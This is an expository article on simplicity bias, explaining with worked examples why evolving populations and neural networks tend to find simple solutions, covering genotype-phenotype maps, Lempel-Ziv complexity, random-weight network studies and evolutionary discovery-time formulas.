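# Simplicity bias in evolutionary search and gradient descent: which solutions are found first, how often and how fast

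## What does it mean for a search method to favour simple solutions?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a search method to reach simple solutions more often, or earlier, than complicated ones that satisfy the objective equally well. It is possible because more than one solution usually satisfies an objective. Biologists study this bias in evolving populations, and machine-learning researchers study it in neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to examples.

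Suppose the points −3, −2 and −1 on a line are labelled blue, and the points 1, 2 and 3 are labelled red. One rule labels every positive number red and everything else blue. A second rule does the same, except that it labels the numbers between 1.4 and 1.6 blue. Both rules label all six points correctly. They differ only between 1.4 and 1.6, where there are no examples, and adding more exceptions between the examples would give more rules that fit.

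In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on Boolean functions of seven inputs, which assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. They trained the networks on the correct outputs for 64 strings and tested them on the other 64. Any pattern of outputs on the unseen strings is compatible with the training data, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit it. A learner that picks among these functions at random does no better than chance on the unseen strings. The trained networks beat chance when the correct function was simple, but did poorly when it was very complex.

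Something other than the data must account for that difference. It is usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method choose one solution over another when both fit the data. Simplicity bias is one kind. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines it for neural networks as a leaning towards simpler hypotheses when more complex ones are equally compatible with the data.

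### Two ways of searching

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, each written as a string of symbols, and gives every candidate a score called its fitness. Fitter candidates leave more copies in the next generation, which is selection, and the copying introduces occasional random errors, which is mutation. The model that Schaper and Louis (2014) used in *The Arrival of the Frequent* is about as plain as such a model can be. The population has a fixed size. To make a new generation, the program draws that many parents at random, with replacement, and a candidate's chance in each draw is proportional to its fitness. Each parent has one offspring, and each letter of the offspring's string changes to some other letter with a small fixed probability. Mutation takes no account of the objective; fitness matters only once a candidate exists. (Evolution strategies, a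 related family of methods, perturb a network's weights at random and move them towards the better-scoring copies.)

Gradient descent usually works on one candidate, here a neural network whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on the training data. The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and each step moves all the weights a little way downhill. For example, suppose the loss is (w − 3)², with a single weight w. At w = 0 the slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The next step takes it to 1.08, and the steps shrink as w approaches 3. Using the whole training set at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes its steps slightly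 noisy. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, because it is easier to analyse.

### Many descriptions, fewer outcomes

Evolutionary search and gradient descent both change one thing and score another. In evolution, mutation alters the genotype, which is an inherited or encoded description, while selection acts on the phenotype, the trait or behaviour that the description produces. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that turns each genotype into a phenotype. In RNA, the best-studied example, the genotype is a sequence in a four-letter alphabet and the phenotype is the pattern of bonds that forms when the molecule folds.

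Many sequences fold into the same structure. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) calls the set of all genotypes that produce a given phenotype its neutral set, and defines the phenotype frequency as the probability that a randomly selected genotype belongs to that set. These frequencies can be very unequal. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports that, for RNA molecules 55 letters long, half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the structures. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) reports unequal frequencies for RNA, a simplified model of protein folding and a model of self-assembling tiles.

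In a neural network, too, many descriptions share one outcome. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the parameter-function map as the rule that takes a setting of the weights to the input-output function that the network computes. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. For a network with seven Boolean inputs, the function is the list of its 128 answers, so two settings of the weights give the same function when their lists match.

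We can count genotypes, but weights vary continuously, so a function's share of the weights is a volume, weighted by the distribution the weights come from. Otherwise, the map from genotypes to phenotypes and the map from weights to functions are the same kind of object. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) cites results on the training of deep networks in support of its account of biological evolution. Mutation and gradient steps could still move through similar maps in quite different ways.

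### Putting a number on simplicity

Here are two strings of sixteen bits:

0101010101010101

0110100010111001

The instruction "print 01 eight times" produces the top string. The bottom string seems to have no description much shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity makes this contrast exact. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal computer, and choosing a different computer changes the value by at most a constant. At sixteen bits the contrast is only suggestive, because the written instruction is longer than the string. At a million bits, the repeating string would still need only a very short program, while a patternless one would need about a million bits.

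No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding the shortest program would mean trying every shorter candidate, but some of these run forever, and no general test can identify those. Researchers therefore use a substitute based on compression, most often Lempel-Ziv complexity. The procedure reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it forms a stretch that has not occurred before. The repeating string splits into three words, 0 | 1 | 01010101010101, because everything after the first two symbols copies what came before. The irregular string splits into seven, 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 1100 | 1.

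Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words reading forwards and backwards, take the average, and multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 4 for these 16-bit strings. Each string gives the same count in both directions, so the scores are 12 and 28. At this length, the measure is good for ranking strings but should not be read as a program length, since it gives 28 for a string of only 16 bits.

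Compression is an imperfect measure of complexity. A short program can generate the digits of π, but a compressor finds no pattern in them and gives them a high complexity score. For a Boolean function, the score also depends on the order of the inputs, which isn't part of the function, although Valle Pérez and colleagues judge the effect negligible for the ordinary numerical order. They also tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, and found that likely functions were simple by those measures too. Other researchers define simplicity differently, for example by the number of neurons a function needs.

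### Common, early or final

People use "simplicity bias" for three different claims, each of which needs its own measurement: that simple solutions take up more of the search space, that a run finds them earlier, and that a run ends on them. Researchers have tended to work on these separately. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), for instance, distinguishes work on parameter-function maps from work that models the dynamics of learning.

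**How common a solution is** can be measured by P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. For small networks, one can estimate P(f) by drawing weights many millions of times and counting how often each function appears. The equivalent for genotypes is phenotype frequency, the probability that a randomly drawn genotype produces a given phenotype. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) states the usual form of simplicity bias, that complex outputs have low probability and high-probability outputs are simple.

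That means simple outputs can also be rare. It also compares only individual outputs, and Dingle and colleagues warn against reading more into it, because complex outputs may far outnumber simple ones. Suppose one simple output has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each of a million complex outputs has a probability of 1 in 2 million. The simple output is 2,000 times likelier than any particular complex one, but half of all random draws still give a complex output.

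**How early a solution appears.** For an evolving population, the measure is discovery time, the time until a phenotype first appears. Schaper and Louis start a population on one phenotype, count the generations until another first appears, and take the median over many runs. A phenotype counts as discovered even if it dies out in the next generation.

For gradient descent, "early" instead refers to a stage within a training run. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses runs in which the loss drops quickly between plateaus. On an early plateau, the network computes a function that a network with fewer neurons could also compute. It then moves to a function that needs more neurons and fits the data better. The claim is therefore about the order in which a run builds up its answer, and it does not compare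 two solutions that fit equally well.

Even claims about which solutions come first differ, and they can't be reduced to one another. *Position* (2026) describes one version in which networks learn simple statistics of the data, such as averages, before more complex ones, and another in which they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. It also raises the possibility that networks just learn whatever patterns occur most often in the training data, and that these may happen to be the simple ones.

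P_OPT(f|S) is the probability that an optimiser OPT, trained on data S from random starting weights, finishes on the function f. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimate it by training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network, each from a fresh random start. They normally stop training each copy after the first pass through the data that leaves it with no training errors. They then record how it labels a set of test examples, and count how often each labelling of the set occurs. The stopping rule matters because the function may change if training continues.

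The natural comparison for P_OPT is P_B(f|S), where B stands for Bayesian. This is the share of f among random draws that get every training example in S right. For functions that fit the data, it equals P(f) rescaled so that the total is 1. If P_OPT and P_B agreed, knowing which solutions are common would be enough to predict where training ends.

That agreement is not guaranteed. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate (small steps), every scale led to more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight,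 the spread was only 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of SGD removed it. The experiment shows that networks with the same architecture and the same near-perfect fit can differ widely in accuracy on new images, depending on their starting weights and training method. Because it measured accuracy rather than complexity, it does not show that training destroyed a preference for simple functions.

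### A toy map

Random sampling is the easiest way to see why common phenotypes tend to be found early. For example, out of 1,000 genotypes, 900 might produce phenotype A, 90 phenotype B and 10 phenotype C. Each draw is equally likely to pick any of the 1,000 genotypes. A phenotype with frequency p first appears on draw k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and it takes 1/p draws on average to appear.

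| Phenotype | Genotypes | Frequency p | Expected draws to first discovery | Chance of no appearance in 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.9 | about 1.1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| B | 90 | 0.09 | about 11 | 39% |
| C | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 90% |

The number of draws needed varies widely between runs. Half of all searches find C within 69 draws, but more than a third still have not found it after 100.

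If the objective rejects A and accepts B and C equally, a search that stops at its first success will stop on B nine times in ten, because B has nine times as many genotypes as C. Frequency alone determines both the order of discovery and the end point of this search. The toy map has a simplicity bias only if B is also simpler than C, which the genotype counts don't determine.

Real search methods depart from this picture to different degrees. An evolving population samples mutants of its current members rather than the whole space, but Schaper and Louis find that discovery time still scales roughly as one over frequency, with exceptions where few or no single mutations lead to the phenotype. Gradient descent starts from random weights and then follows the slope, so the 1/p rule doesn't predict how long it takes to find a solution.

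## Why do random draws produce simple outcomes so often?

In the toy map, the number of genotypes behind a phenotype was unrelated to how simple the phenotype was. But in many real maps, the phenotypes with the most genotypes tend to be simple. The usual explanation comes from the theory of random computer programs, which Johnston and colleagues introduce with the image of monkeys at typewriters.

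### Random typing and random programs

Suppose a monkey hits keys at random on a keyboard with M keys, and we are waiting for the 1,000-digit string 010101… On a typewriter, each keystroke is right with probability 1/M, so the chance of getting the whole string is 1/M^1000. Every other string of 1,000 characters has exactly the same chance. Now connect the keyboard to a computer that runs whatever the monkey types. These 21 characters produce the same string:

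print "01" 500 times;

The chance of typing the 21 characters at random is 1/M^21, where M is the number of keys. With 50 keys, that is about 1 in 5 × 10^35, compared with 1 in 10^1699 on the typewriter.

The computer raises the probability of a patternless string of 0s and 1s by much less, because even the shortest encoding of its 1,000 digits takes about 177 keystrokes on a 50-key keyboard. So the computer makes patterned strings far more likely than patternless ones, although the monkey still hits every key equally often.

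The coding theorem makes this exact. Coin tosses replace the monkey, and a universal computer reads the resulting bits as a program. The programming language is set up so that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, which means that a program of l bits turns up with probability 2^(−l). The probability P(x) of getting the output x is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that print x. The shortest of them has length K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, so P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). As Dingle and colleagues recount, Levin later proved the less obvious half, that the longer programs add no more than a constant factor:

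2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

Here O(1) is a quantity that stays below a fixed limit for every x. Up to a constant factor, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability, so the common outputs of a universal computer are the simple ones.

Something similar happens with genotypes of a fixed length. Suppose a genotype has 100 bits, and one phenotype needs 20 of them to take particular values. The other 80 are free, so 2^80 genotypes produce it. If a phenotype needs 60 particular bits, only 2^40 genotypes produce it, about a trillionth as many. Johnston and colleagues argue that symmetric shapes are common because a shape made of repeated parts needs fewer instructions, which leaves more of the genotype free to vary.

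### A bound for ordinary maps

The coding theorem doesn't apply directly to maps such as RNA folding, because the folding rules turn every sequence into a structure but can't run arbitrary programs. Also, nobody can compute K(x) in general, and the theorem's constant is unknown. Dingle and colleagues therefore derived a weaker result that covers such maps.

Their argument starts with a way to describe any output of a known map. A program runs the map on every input, counts how many inputs lead to each output, and gives each output a code word, with shorter words for more frequent outputs. A standard coding scheme needs about 1 − log₂P bits for an output of probability P, so an output that comes from 1 input in 1,024 gets a code word of 11 bits. Given the map, the number of inputs and a code word, a program could rebuild the list and look up the output. A common output therefore has a short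 description if the map does too.

Replacing the true complexity with a computable estimate gives the simplicity-bias bound:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b)

P(p) is the probability that a randomly chosen input produces the output p, which might be a phenotype or a function. K̃(p) is the estimated complexity of p, usually its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map and the complexity measure, but not on p. A larger a makes the upper bound on P(p) fall faster as complexity rises, and changing b moves the whole bound up or down.

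Dingle and colleagues can often predict both constants. They expect the ceiling to be lowest for the most complex outputs, at about 1/N, where N is the number of possible outputs. The constant a is then roughly log₂N divided by the highest complexity, and they set b to zero unless a small sample suggests otherwise. For RNA molecules 55 letters long, they estimate a at 0.32, so the ceiling falls about ninefold for every ten units of added complexity.

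The move from true to estimated complexity is a working assumption, which they justify by testing it. They also list conditions that the map should meet:

- It has many more inputs than outputs, which leaves room for unequal probabilities.
- It has many possible outputs.
- It is not linear, because linear maps can't favour any output.
- It doesn't mainly produce outputs like the digits of π, whose complexity a compressor overestimates.
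- It is simple, in the sense that describing the map takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.

They show why the last condition matters with a map from 32-bit strings to 32-bit strings. The input is multiplied by a 32 × 32 table of randomly chosen +1s and −1s, and each of the 32 results becomes a 0 if it is negative and a 1 otherwise. The map was very strongly biased. Of the billion inputs they tried, half led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. But the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the table's random entries determined which outputs were common. They then built tables in which each row was the row above shifted by one place, so the top row determined the rest. A bias towards simple outputs appeared only when the top row was very simple.

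There is no general theory of when this change happens. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, a 2024 paper, still describes which systems show simplicity bias as an open question. The bound restricts the direction of any bias but doesn't guarantee that there is one. Mingard and colleagues point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that a map could give all its outputs the same probability without violating the bound.

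### Simple outcomes that are rare

The bound is only an upper limit because a high probability guarantees a short code word, but a low probability doesn't guarantee a high complexity. A rare output gets a long code word in this scheme but may still have a short description of another kind. On a universal computer, an output with a short description can't be rare, since the description is itself a program that random typing will produce fairly often. But an ordinary map may have no input that makes use of the short description.

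Dingle and colleagues expect that most possible outputs lie well below the ceiling, but that a randomly chosen input will probably produce an output near it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that the further an output's probability falls below the ceiling, the simpler the inputs that produce it. A counting argument shows why. Take a map with 50-bit inputs and an output that needs only 10 bits to describe. The ceiling would allow about 2^40 inputs to produce that output, but suppose that only 32 do. Each of those inputs can be described with 10 bits for the output and 5 more to say which of the 32 it is. That makes about 15 bits (ignoring constants)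 for a 50-bit string, so all 32 inputs are unusually simple.

Simple inputs are scarce, since fewer than 1 string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. This limits how often random draws can land on outputs far below the ceiling, however many such outputs exist. The paper tests this idea on three maps, including one for RNA molecules 15 letters long. The maps are small because the test usually requires running every possible input.

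### Sampling biological maps

Dingle and colleagues drew 20,000 random RNA sequences of 55 letters and computed how each would fold. There are about 10^33 such sequences and 10^13 structures, too many for counting repeats in the sample to give useful frequencies, so they used a separate program to estimate how many sequences fold into each structure they had found. They measured each structure's complexity by writing it as a string of 110 bits and compressing it. The probabilities fell with complexity much as the bound predicted, and setting b to zero instead of fitting it still gave a reasonable upper limit. The pattern was much less clear for molecules of only about ten letters.

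The compression score uses only the written structure, not the folding rules, so this is a fairly independent test. However, random sequences mostly fold into common structures, so the sample would miss most of the rare ones, including any that are simple.

Johnston and colleagues sampled genomes in a model of self-assembling tiles. The genome is a string of bits that specifies up to 16 square tiles, with one of 64 types of interface on each edge. A simulation puts down one tile and keeps adding others wherever two edges match, until nothing more fits. The phenotype is the finished shape, a polyomino. The team ran the assembly 20 times for each genome and discarded genomes whose shape varied between runs or grew beyond a size limit.

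Among 10^8 random genomes, the frequencies of shapes varied over many orders of magnitude, and only shapes of low complexity were very frequent. Evolving populations produced 16-tile shapes at similar relative rates. Complexity here is the number of interfaces in the smallest genome found for a shape. This measure is close to the proposed cause, because a shape that needs fewer interfaces leaves more of the genome free to vary. The search for the smallest genome is also less accurate for rare shapes, which could make them look more complex than they are. Johnston and colleagues report that modest sampling was accurate enough for most shapes and that other complexity measures gave similar results. Even so, the experiment is more an illustration of the mechanism than a strong test of it.

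Their third system is a model of the yeast cell cycle with 60 coupled differential equations and 156 biochemical parameters. To draw a random "genotype", they multiplied the normal value of each parameter by one of eight factors between 0.25 and 2. They drew five million genotypes and, for each one, tracked the concentration of one protein complex through a full cycle. They divided the cycle into 50 steps and recorded a 1 for each step in which the concentration was rising or level and a 0 for each step in which it was falling.

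Simple curves were exponentially more likely than complex ones. The curve of normal yeast was the simplest found and also the most likely. All the draws came from a range built around the normal values, which helps explain why that curve was the most likely, but the general trend is harder to explain that way. Dingle and colleagues found a similar trend in a smaller model of daily biological rhythms, with nine equations and 15 parameters, where 2% of the outputs accounted for half the inputs.

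### Networks with random weights

Repeating the experiment with random weights instead of random genomes gives an estimate of P(f) for untrained neural networks. Training may not preserve these probabilities, although *Deep lifts* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that they account for a significant part of SGD's bias toward some functions over others.

In an early test in 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a network with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The neurons were ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If all 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38) were equally likely, even 10^10 draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. But the random networks produced some functions repeatedly. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and changing the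 distribution of the weights made little difference.

They also ranked the functions by frequency and found that frequency was roughly proportional to one over the rank. If that pattern held for all 2^128 functions, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because a sample of 10^10 can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks should obey the simplicity-bias bound because the map from weights to functions is simple. A program that computes the map only has to read in the weights and evaluate the network on every combination of input values. The length of that program grows slowly as inputs are added, while a typical function of n inputs takes 2^n bits to describe. But with seven inputs, a function takes only 128 bits, and no realistic program for evaluating a network is that short. The argument therefore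 applies only to much larger problems, and the evidence that the bound works for seven inputs is experimental.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

The bias of ReLU networks is hard to change, which is a drawback for testing these ideas. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore used tanh neurons, which squeeze any number into the range from −1 to 1. These networks behave in two different ways, depending on the size of their weights.

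Suppose such a network, with many layers and random weights, receives two slightly different inputs. In the ordered regime, where the weights are small, the difference shrinks from layer to layer and the two outputs end up nearly the same. In the chaotic regime, where the weights are large, most neurons sit close to −1 or 1, and a small change in the input can flip some of them. The difference then grows from layer to layer until the two outputs are unrelated. With infinitely large weights and infinitely many layers, the output for each input is like a separate coin toss, so every function is equally likely.

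Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew the weights of ten-layer networks with seven Boolean inputs from a normal distribution, taking samples of 10^8 draws. The preference for simple functions weakened as they raised the distribution's standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the results looked like those for ReLU networks, whose bias barely changed with σ_w.

The researchers estimated that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were each about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Yet a random draw nearly always gave a complex function, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and a draw is about equally likely to have any complexity. The researchers saw something close to this at σ_w = 1. If the probability of each function fell slightly more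 slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 units more complex would turn up about 1,000 times as often in total.

The effect extended beyond Boolean functions. When the researchers gave random ten-layer networks 1,000 images of handwritten digits, raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made complex labellings much more likely. Here they measured complexity by how densely the boundaries between labels were packed.

The argument from random programs does not predict any of this, because its bound leaves out details that determine how strong the bias is. Raising σ_w from 1 to 8 changes only one number in the map's description, so the map stays just as simple. The bound still holds in the chaotic regime, but the probabilities of simple functions fall further below it as the distribution becomes more even.

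### Which parts of a network matter?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) looked for those details by comparing many kinds of untrained network. They gave each network two inputs, computed its output at every point of a regular grid, and treated the result as a greyscale picture. They scored the picture's complexity in three ways. The first score is the average frequency of the waves needed to build the picture, so rapid variation counts as complex. The second uses polynomials instead of waves, and the third is based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The three scores agreed closely.

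ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures at every depth and weight size tested, with almost no variation between draws. They can represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random draws are unlikely to produce. Networks with similar activation functions, such as GELU, behaved almost the same way. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with larger weights or more layers.

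There is a simple reason why weight size matters so little for ReLUs. Doubling everything that goes into a ReLU doubles what comes out, so multiplying all the weights and biases in a layer by the same positive number rescales the output without changing its shape. Tanh has no such property. (Some of the weights in these tests were larger than people normally use to start training.)

Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, pushed every type of network towards low complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales signals to a standard size, removed most of the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, and the number of neurons per layer had no effect. Random transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also produced sequences of low complexity, and changes to their architecture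 could alter that complexity.

Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its outputs look like static, and they found it practically useless for learning. They conclude that an architecture favours a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. This suggests that the simplicity bias of ordinary networks depends a good deal on the components engineers chose.

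### Are the simple functions just nearly constant ones?

Perhaps random networks often compute simple functions only because they tend to give the same output for almost every input. A network that outputs 0 for every input computes the simplest possible function, and functions with only a few 1s among their outputs are also simple.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied the perceptron, a single-layer network that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. For a perceptron with n Boolean inputs and no added constant, let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which it outputs 1. They proved that every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n), as long as positive and negative weights are equally likely.

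The proof separates the sizes of the weights from their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the perceptron outputs 1 for three of the four possible input combinations if both weights are positive, two if only the larger is positive, one if only the smaller is positive, and none if neither is. Each choice of signs gives a different t, and all four choices are equally likely. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of inputs and almost any sizes.

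Very few functions have a t near 0 or 2^n, so each of them gets a large share of the probability. With five inputs, the function that always answers 0 has a probability of 1 in 32. The perceptron can also compute 370 balanced functions, which answer 1 to exactly half of the 32 possible input combinations. Together they have a probability of 1 in 32, so on average each is 370 times less likely than the constant function. This proves that a bias exists, whereas the argument from random programs only shows which direction a bias would take.

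Adding ReLU layers strengthens the effect. With enough layers, or with large enough random constants added inside the network, the two constant functions take up nearly all the probability.

But simple functions are still favoured when the number of 1s is fixed. In the five-input perceptron, the function whose answers run 010101… is balanced and very simple, since it just copies one of the inputs. It was about three times as likely as the average balanced function with uniformly distributed weights, and about ten times as likely with normally distributed weights. This effect is modest compared with the factor of 370, though the relative sizes of the two effects may differ in deeper networks.

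Coding the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 gives a cleaner test. Flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the perceptron's weighted sum, so it outputs 1 for exactly half of all possible inputs. This rules out nearly constant functions, but simpler functions were still more likely.

In a well-known paper, *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved that very wide random ReLU networks are insensitive to small changes in their input. For strings of n bits, the nearest string with a different answer is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bit flips away, which is nearly five flips when n is 1,000. For a function picked uniformly at random, some string one flip away almost always has a different answer. This doesn't settle the matter, because nearly constant functions are insensitive too, so the sceptic would expect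 the same result. A function can also have a short description and still be sensitive. The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s is odd, takes one line to describe, yet flipping any bit changes its answer.

The results for larger networks are clearer evidence against the sceptic. In the ten-layer tanh networks at σ_w = 1, random draws were spread almost evenly over levels of complexity, so they can't have been mostly constant functions. The frequency score in *Neural Redshift* ignores the constant part of the output and depends only on how the rest varies, so even a ReLU network with a nearly flat output gets a low score only if its variation is smooth.

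## How long does an evolving population take to find a given outcome?

In an evolving population, the only new candidates are mutants of current members, so the wait for a new phenotype depends on how often it appears among those mutants. The 1/p rule for random draws therefore doesn't apply directly.

Schaper and Louis turned this into a formula. With N genomes of L letters and a mutation probability of μ per letter, each generation brings about NLμ new mutations. Let φ be the chance that one mutation turns the current phenotype into phenotype p, averaged over all the genotypes that produce the current phenotype. The population then produces p about NLμφ times per generation. If these events are independent, the chance that none happens in T generations is e^(−NLμφT), and setting this to one half gives the median discovery time:

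T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

For example, 1,000 genomes of 12 letters with μ = 0.01 have about 120 mutations per generation. A phenotype with φ = 10^(−3) appears 0.12 times per generation on average, so the median wait is 0.693/0.12, or about 6 generations. With φ = 10^(−5), the median wait is about 580 generations. Waits vary widely, and one run in a hundred takes more than 38 generations to find the phenotype with φ = 10^(−3). A phenotype with φ above 1/120 appears more than once per generation on average, and the population usually finds it almost immediately.

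A longer genome shortens the wait if φ stays the same, because L is in the denominator, but changing L can also change φ. In *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026) separated these effects with small logic circuits. Each circuit has two inputs and is built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. A mutation rewires one connection. The starting circuit computes NAND, the target is AND, and fitness is the share of the four input combinations that the circuit gets right.

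In the main experiment, only three wires of the starting circuit affected its output, however many gates it had. The number of mutations needed grew almost in proportion to the number of gates, from about 90 with 10 gates to about 7,400 with 1,000, because most mutations hit wires that did nothing. When every wire in the starting circuit mattered, the number of mutations needed hardly changed with size. The number of possible circuits grows extremely fast with size in both cases, so it can't determine how many mutations are needed. That depended on the share of mutations that improved fitness. Larger circuits also mutate more often, so the time to reach AND stayed flat in the first case and fell in the second. This model has only 16 phenotypes and needs at most four improvements, and the reasoning may fail where no helpful mutation is close by.

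### One genotype at a time

The formula assumes that the population is spread over many genotypes, so that its mutants are a fair sample of the phenotypes the current one can mutate into. When NLμ is well below 1, mutants are rare and nearly all members are identical. The population then stays at one genotype until a neutral mutant, one with the same phenotype, happens to take over.

Let ρ be the share of mutations that are neutral. Neutral mutants arise NLμρ times per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over, so the population moves to a new genotype about once every 1/(Lμρ) generations. In the meantime, it produces only mutants of its current genotype. An RNA sequence has 3L of these, since each letter can change to three others, and any particular one appears about once every 3/(Nμ) generations.

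Suppose μ in the earlier example falls to 10^(−6), and half of all mutations are neutral. The population then moves to a new genotype about every 167,000 generations, while each of its 36 possible mutants appears every 3,000. It produces each mutant about 56 times before it moves. If none of them has phenotype p, waiting longer on that genotype won't produce it.

The chance that a genotype has p among its mutants is about 3Lφ. For φ = 10^(−5) that is 1 in 2,800, so the population has to visit thousands of genotypes. The median discovery time becomes

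T = ln 2 / (3L²μρφ)

which is about 320 million generations here. The earlier formula would give 5.8 million. Population size has dropped out, because extra copies of one genotype only repeat the same mutants, but φ remains, because it determines how many genotypes have p within reach. If the population is much smaller than the genome is long, it usually moves on before trying all the mutants, and the earlier formula applies again.

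Schaper and Louis tested the formulas on an artificial map that assigns 17 million genotypes at random to 58 phenotypes. They gave every phenotype except the starting one a fitness of zero, so new phenotypes died out at once and the population kept its starting phenotype. The median times to find a phenotype over 100 runs matched the formulas for both diverse and uniform populations. For populations in between, the formulas needed one fitted correction factor.

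### Ten orders of magnitude in RNA

RNA is a harder test because its map from sequences to folds has patterns of its own. Schaper and Louis computed the fold of all 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 letters, which form 11,219 different structures. They started populations of 100 on the third most common structure, with a mutation rate of μ = 10^(−5). The most common alternatives appeared in about 1,000 generations. After 2 billion generations, more than 42% of the structures that single mutations could reach had still not appeared. They estimated that finding them all would take more than 10^13 generations.

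φ predicted the order of discovery well but not exactly. Structures with nearly the same φ could differ about tenfold in discovery time, and the search was slower overall than the formula predicted. Neighbouring RNA sequences tend to have similar mutants, so a neutral mutation brings fewer new structures within reach than the formula assumes.

A structure can be common overall and still have a φ of exactly zero from a particular starting point, as did some of the 2,580 structures that no single mutation could reach from the starting set. One physical reason is that turning a C–G bond into a G–C bond takes two mutations at once, so the sequences for one structure can fall into separate groups that single mutations can't connect without changing the structure. Double mutants occur about once every 250,000 generations in these populations, and four of the most common structures that single mutations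 couldn't reach appeared on that timescale. The simulations were too short for most of the others to appear.

Populations evolving under selection also find some phenotypes much more often than others. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes 1,000 populations of self-copying programs evolving under selection for logic operations. Together, the populations found all 512 possible phenotypes, but 60% of the phenotypes appeared in only a tenth of the populations, while 12% appeared in more than nine-tenths.

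None of this yet says that simple phenotypes appear sooner. Random genotypes often produce simple phenotypes, but φ depends on the current phenotype as well as the new one. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* makes the link with a bound on φ for a change from phenotype q to phenotype p:

φ ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p|q) − b)

Here K̃(p|q) is the estimated amount of extra information needed to describe p for someone who already has q. If a is 1 and b is 0, each extra bit doubles the shortest median wait that the bound allows. With 120 mutations per generation, that minimum is about 6 generations for a change that requires 10 extra bits and about 6,000 for one that requires 20. A complicated phenotype can appear quickly if it resembles the current one. The bound is only a minimum, so a simple phenotype may take far longer than it suggests.

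The paper tests the bound on five models, including models of daily rhythms, gene regulation and the shapes of seal teeth. The expected trend appears in all of them except perhaps a simplified model of protein folding, but the bound rarely passes all three of the paper's tests of predictive accuracy.

### Arrival of the frequent

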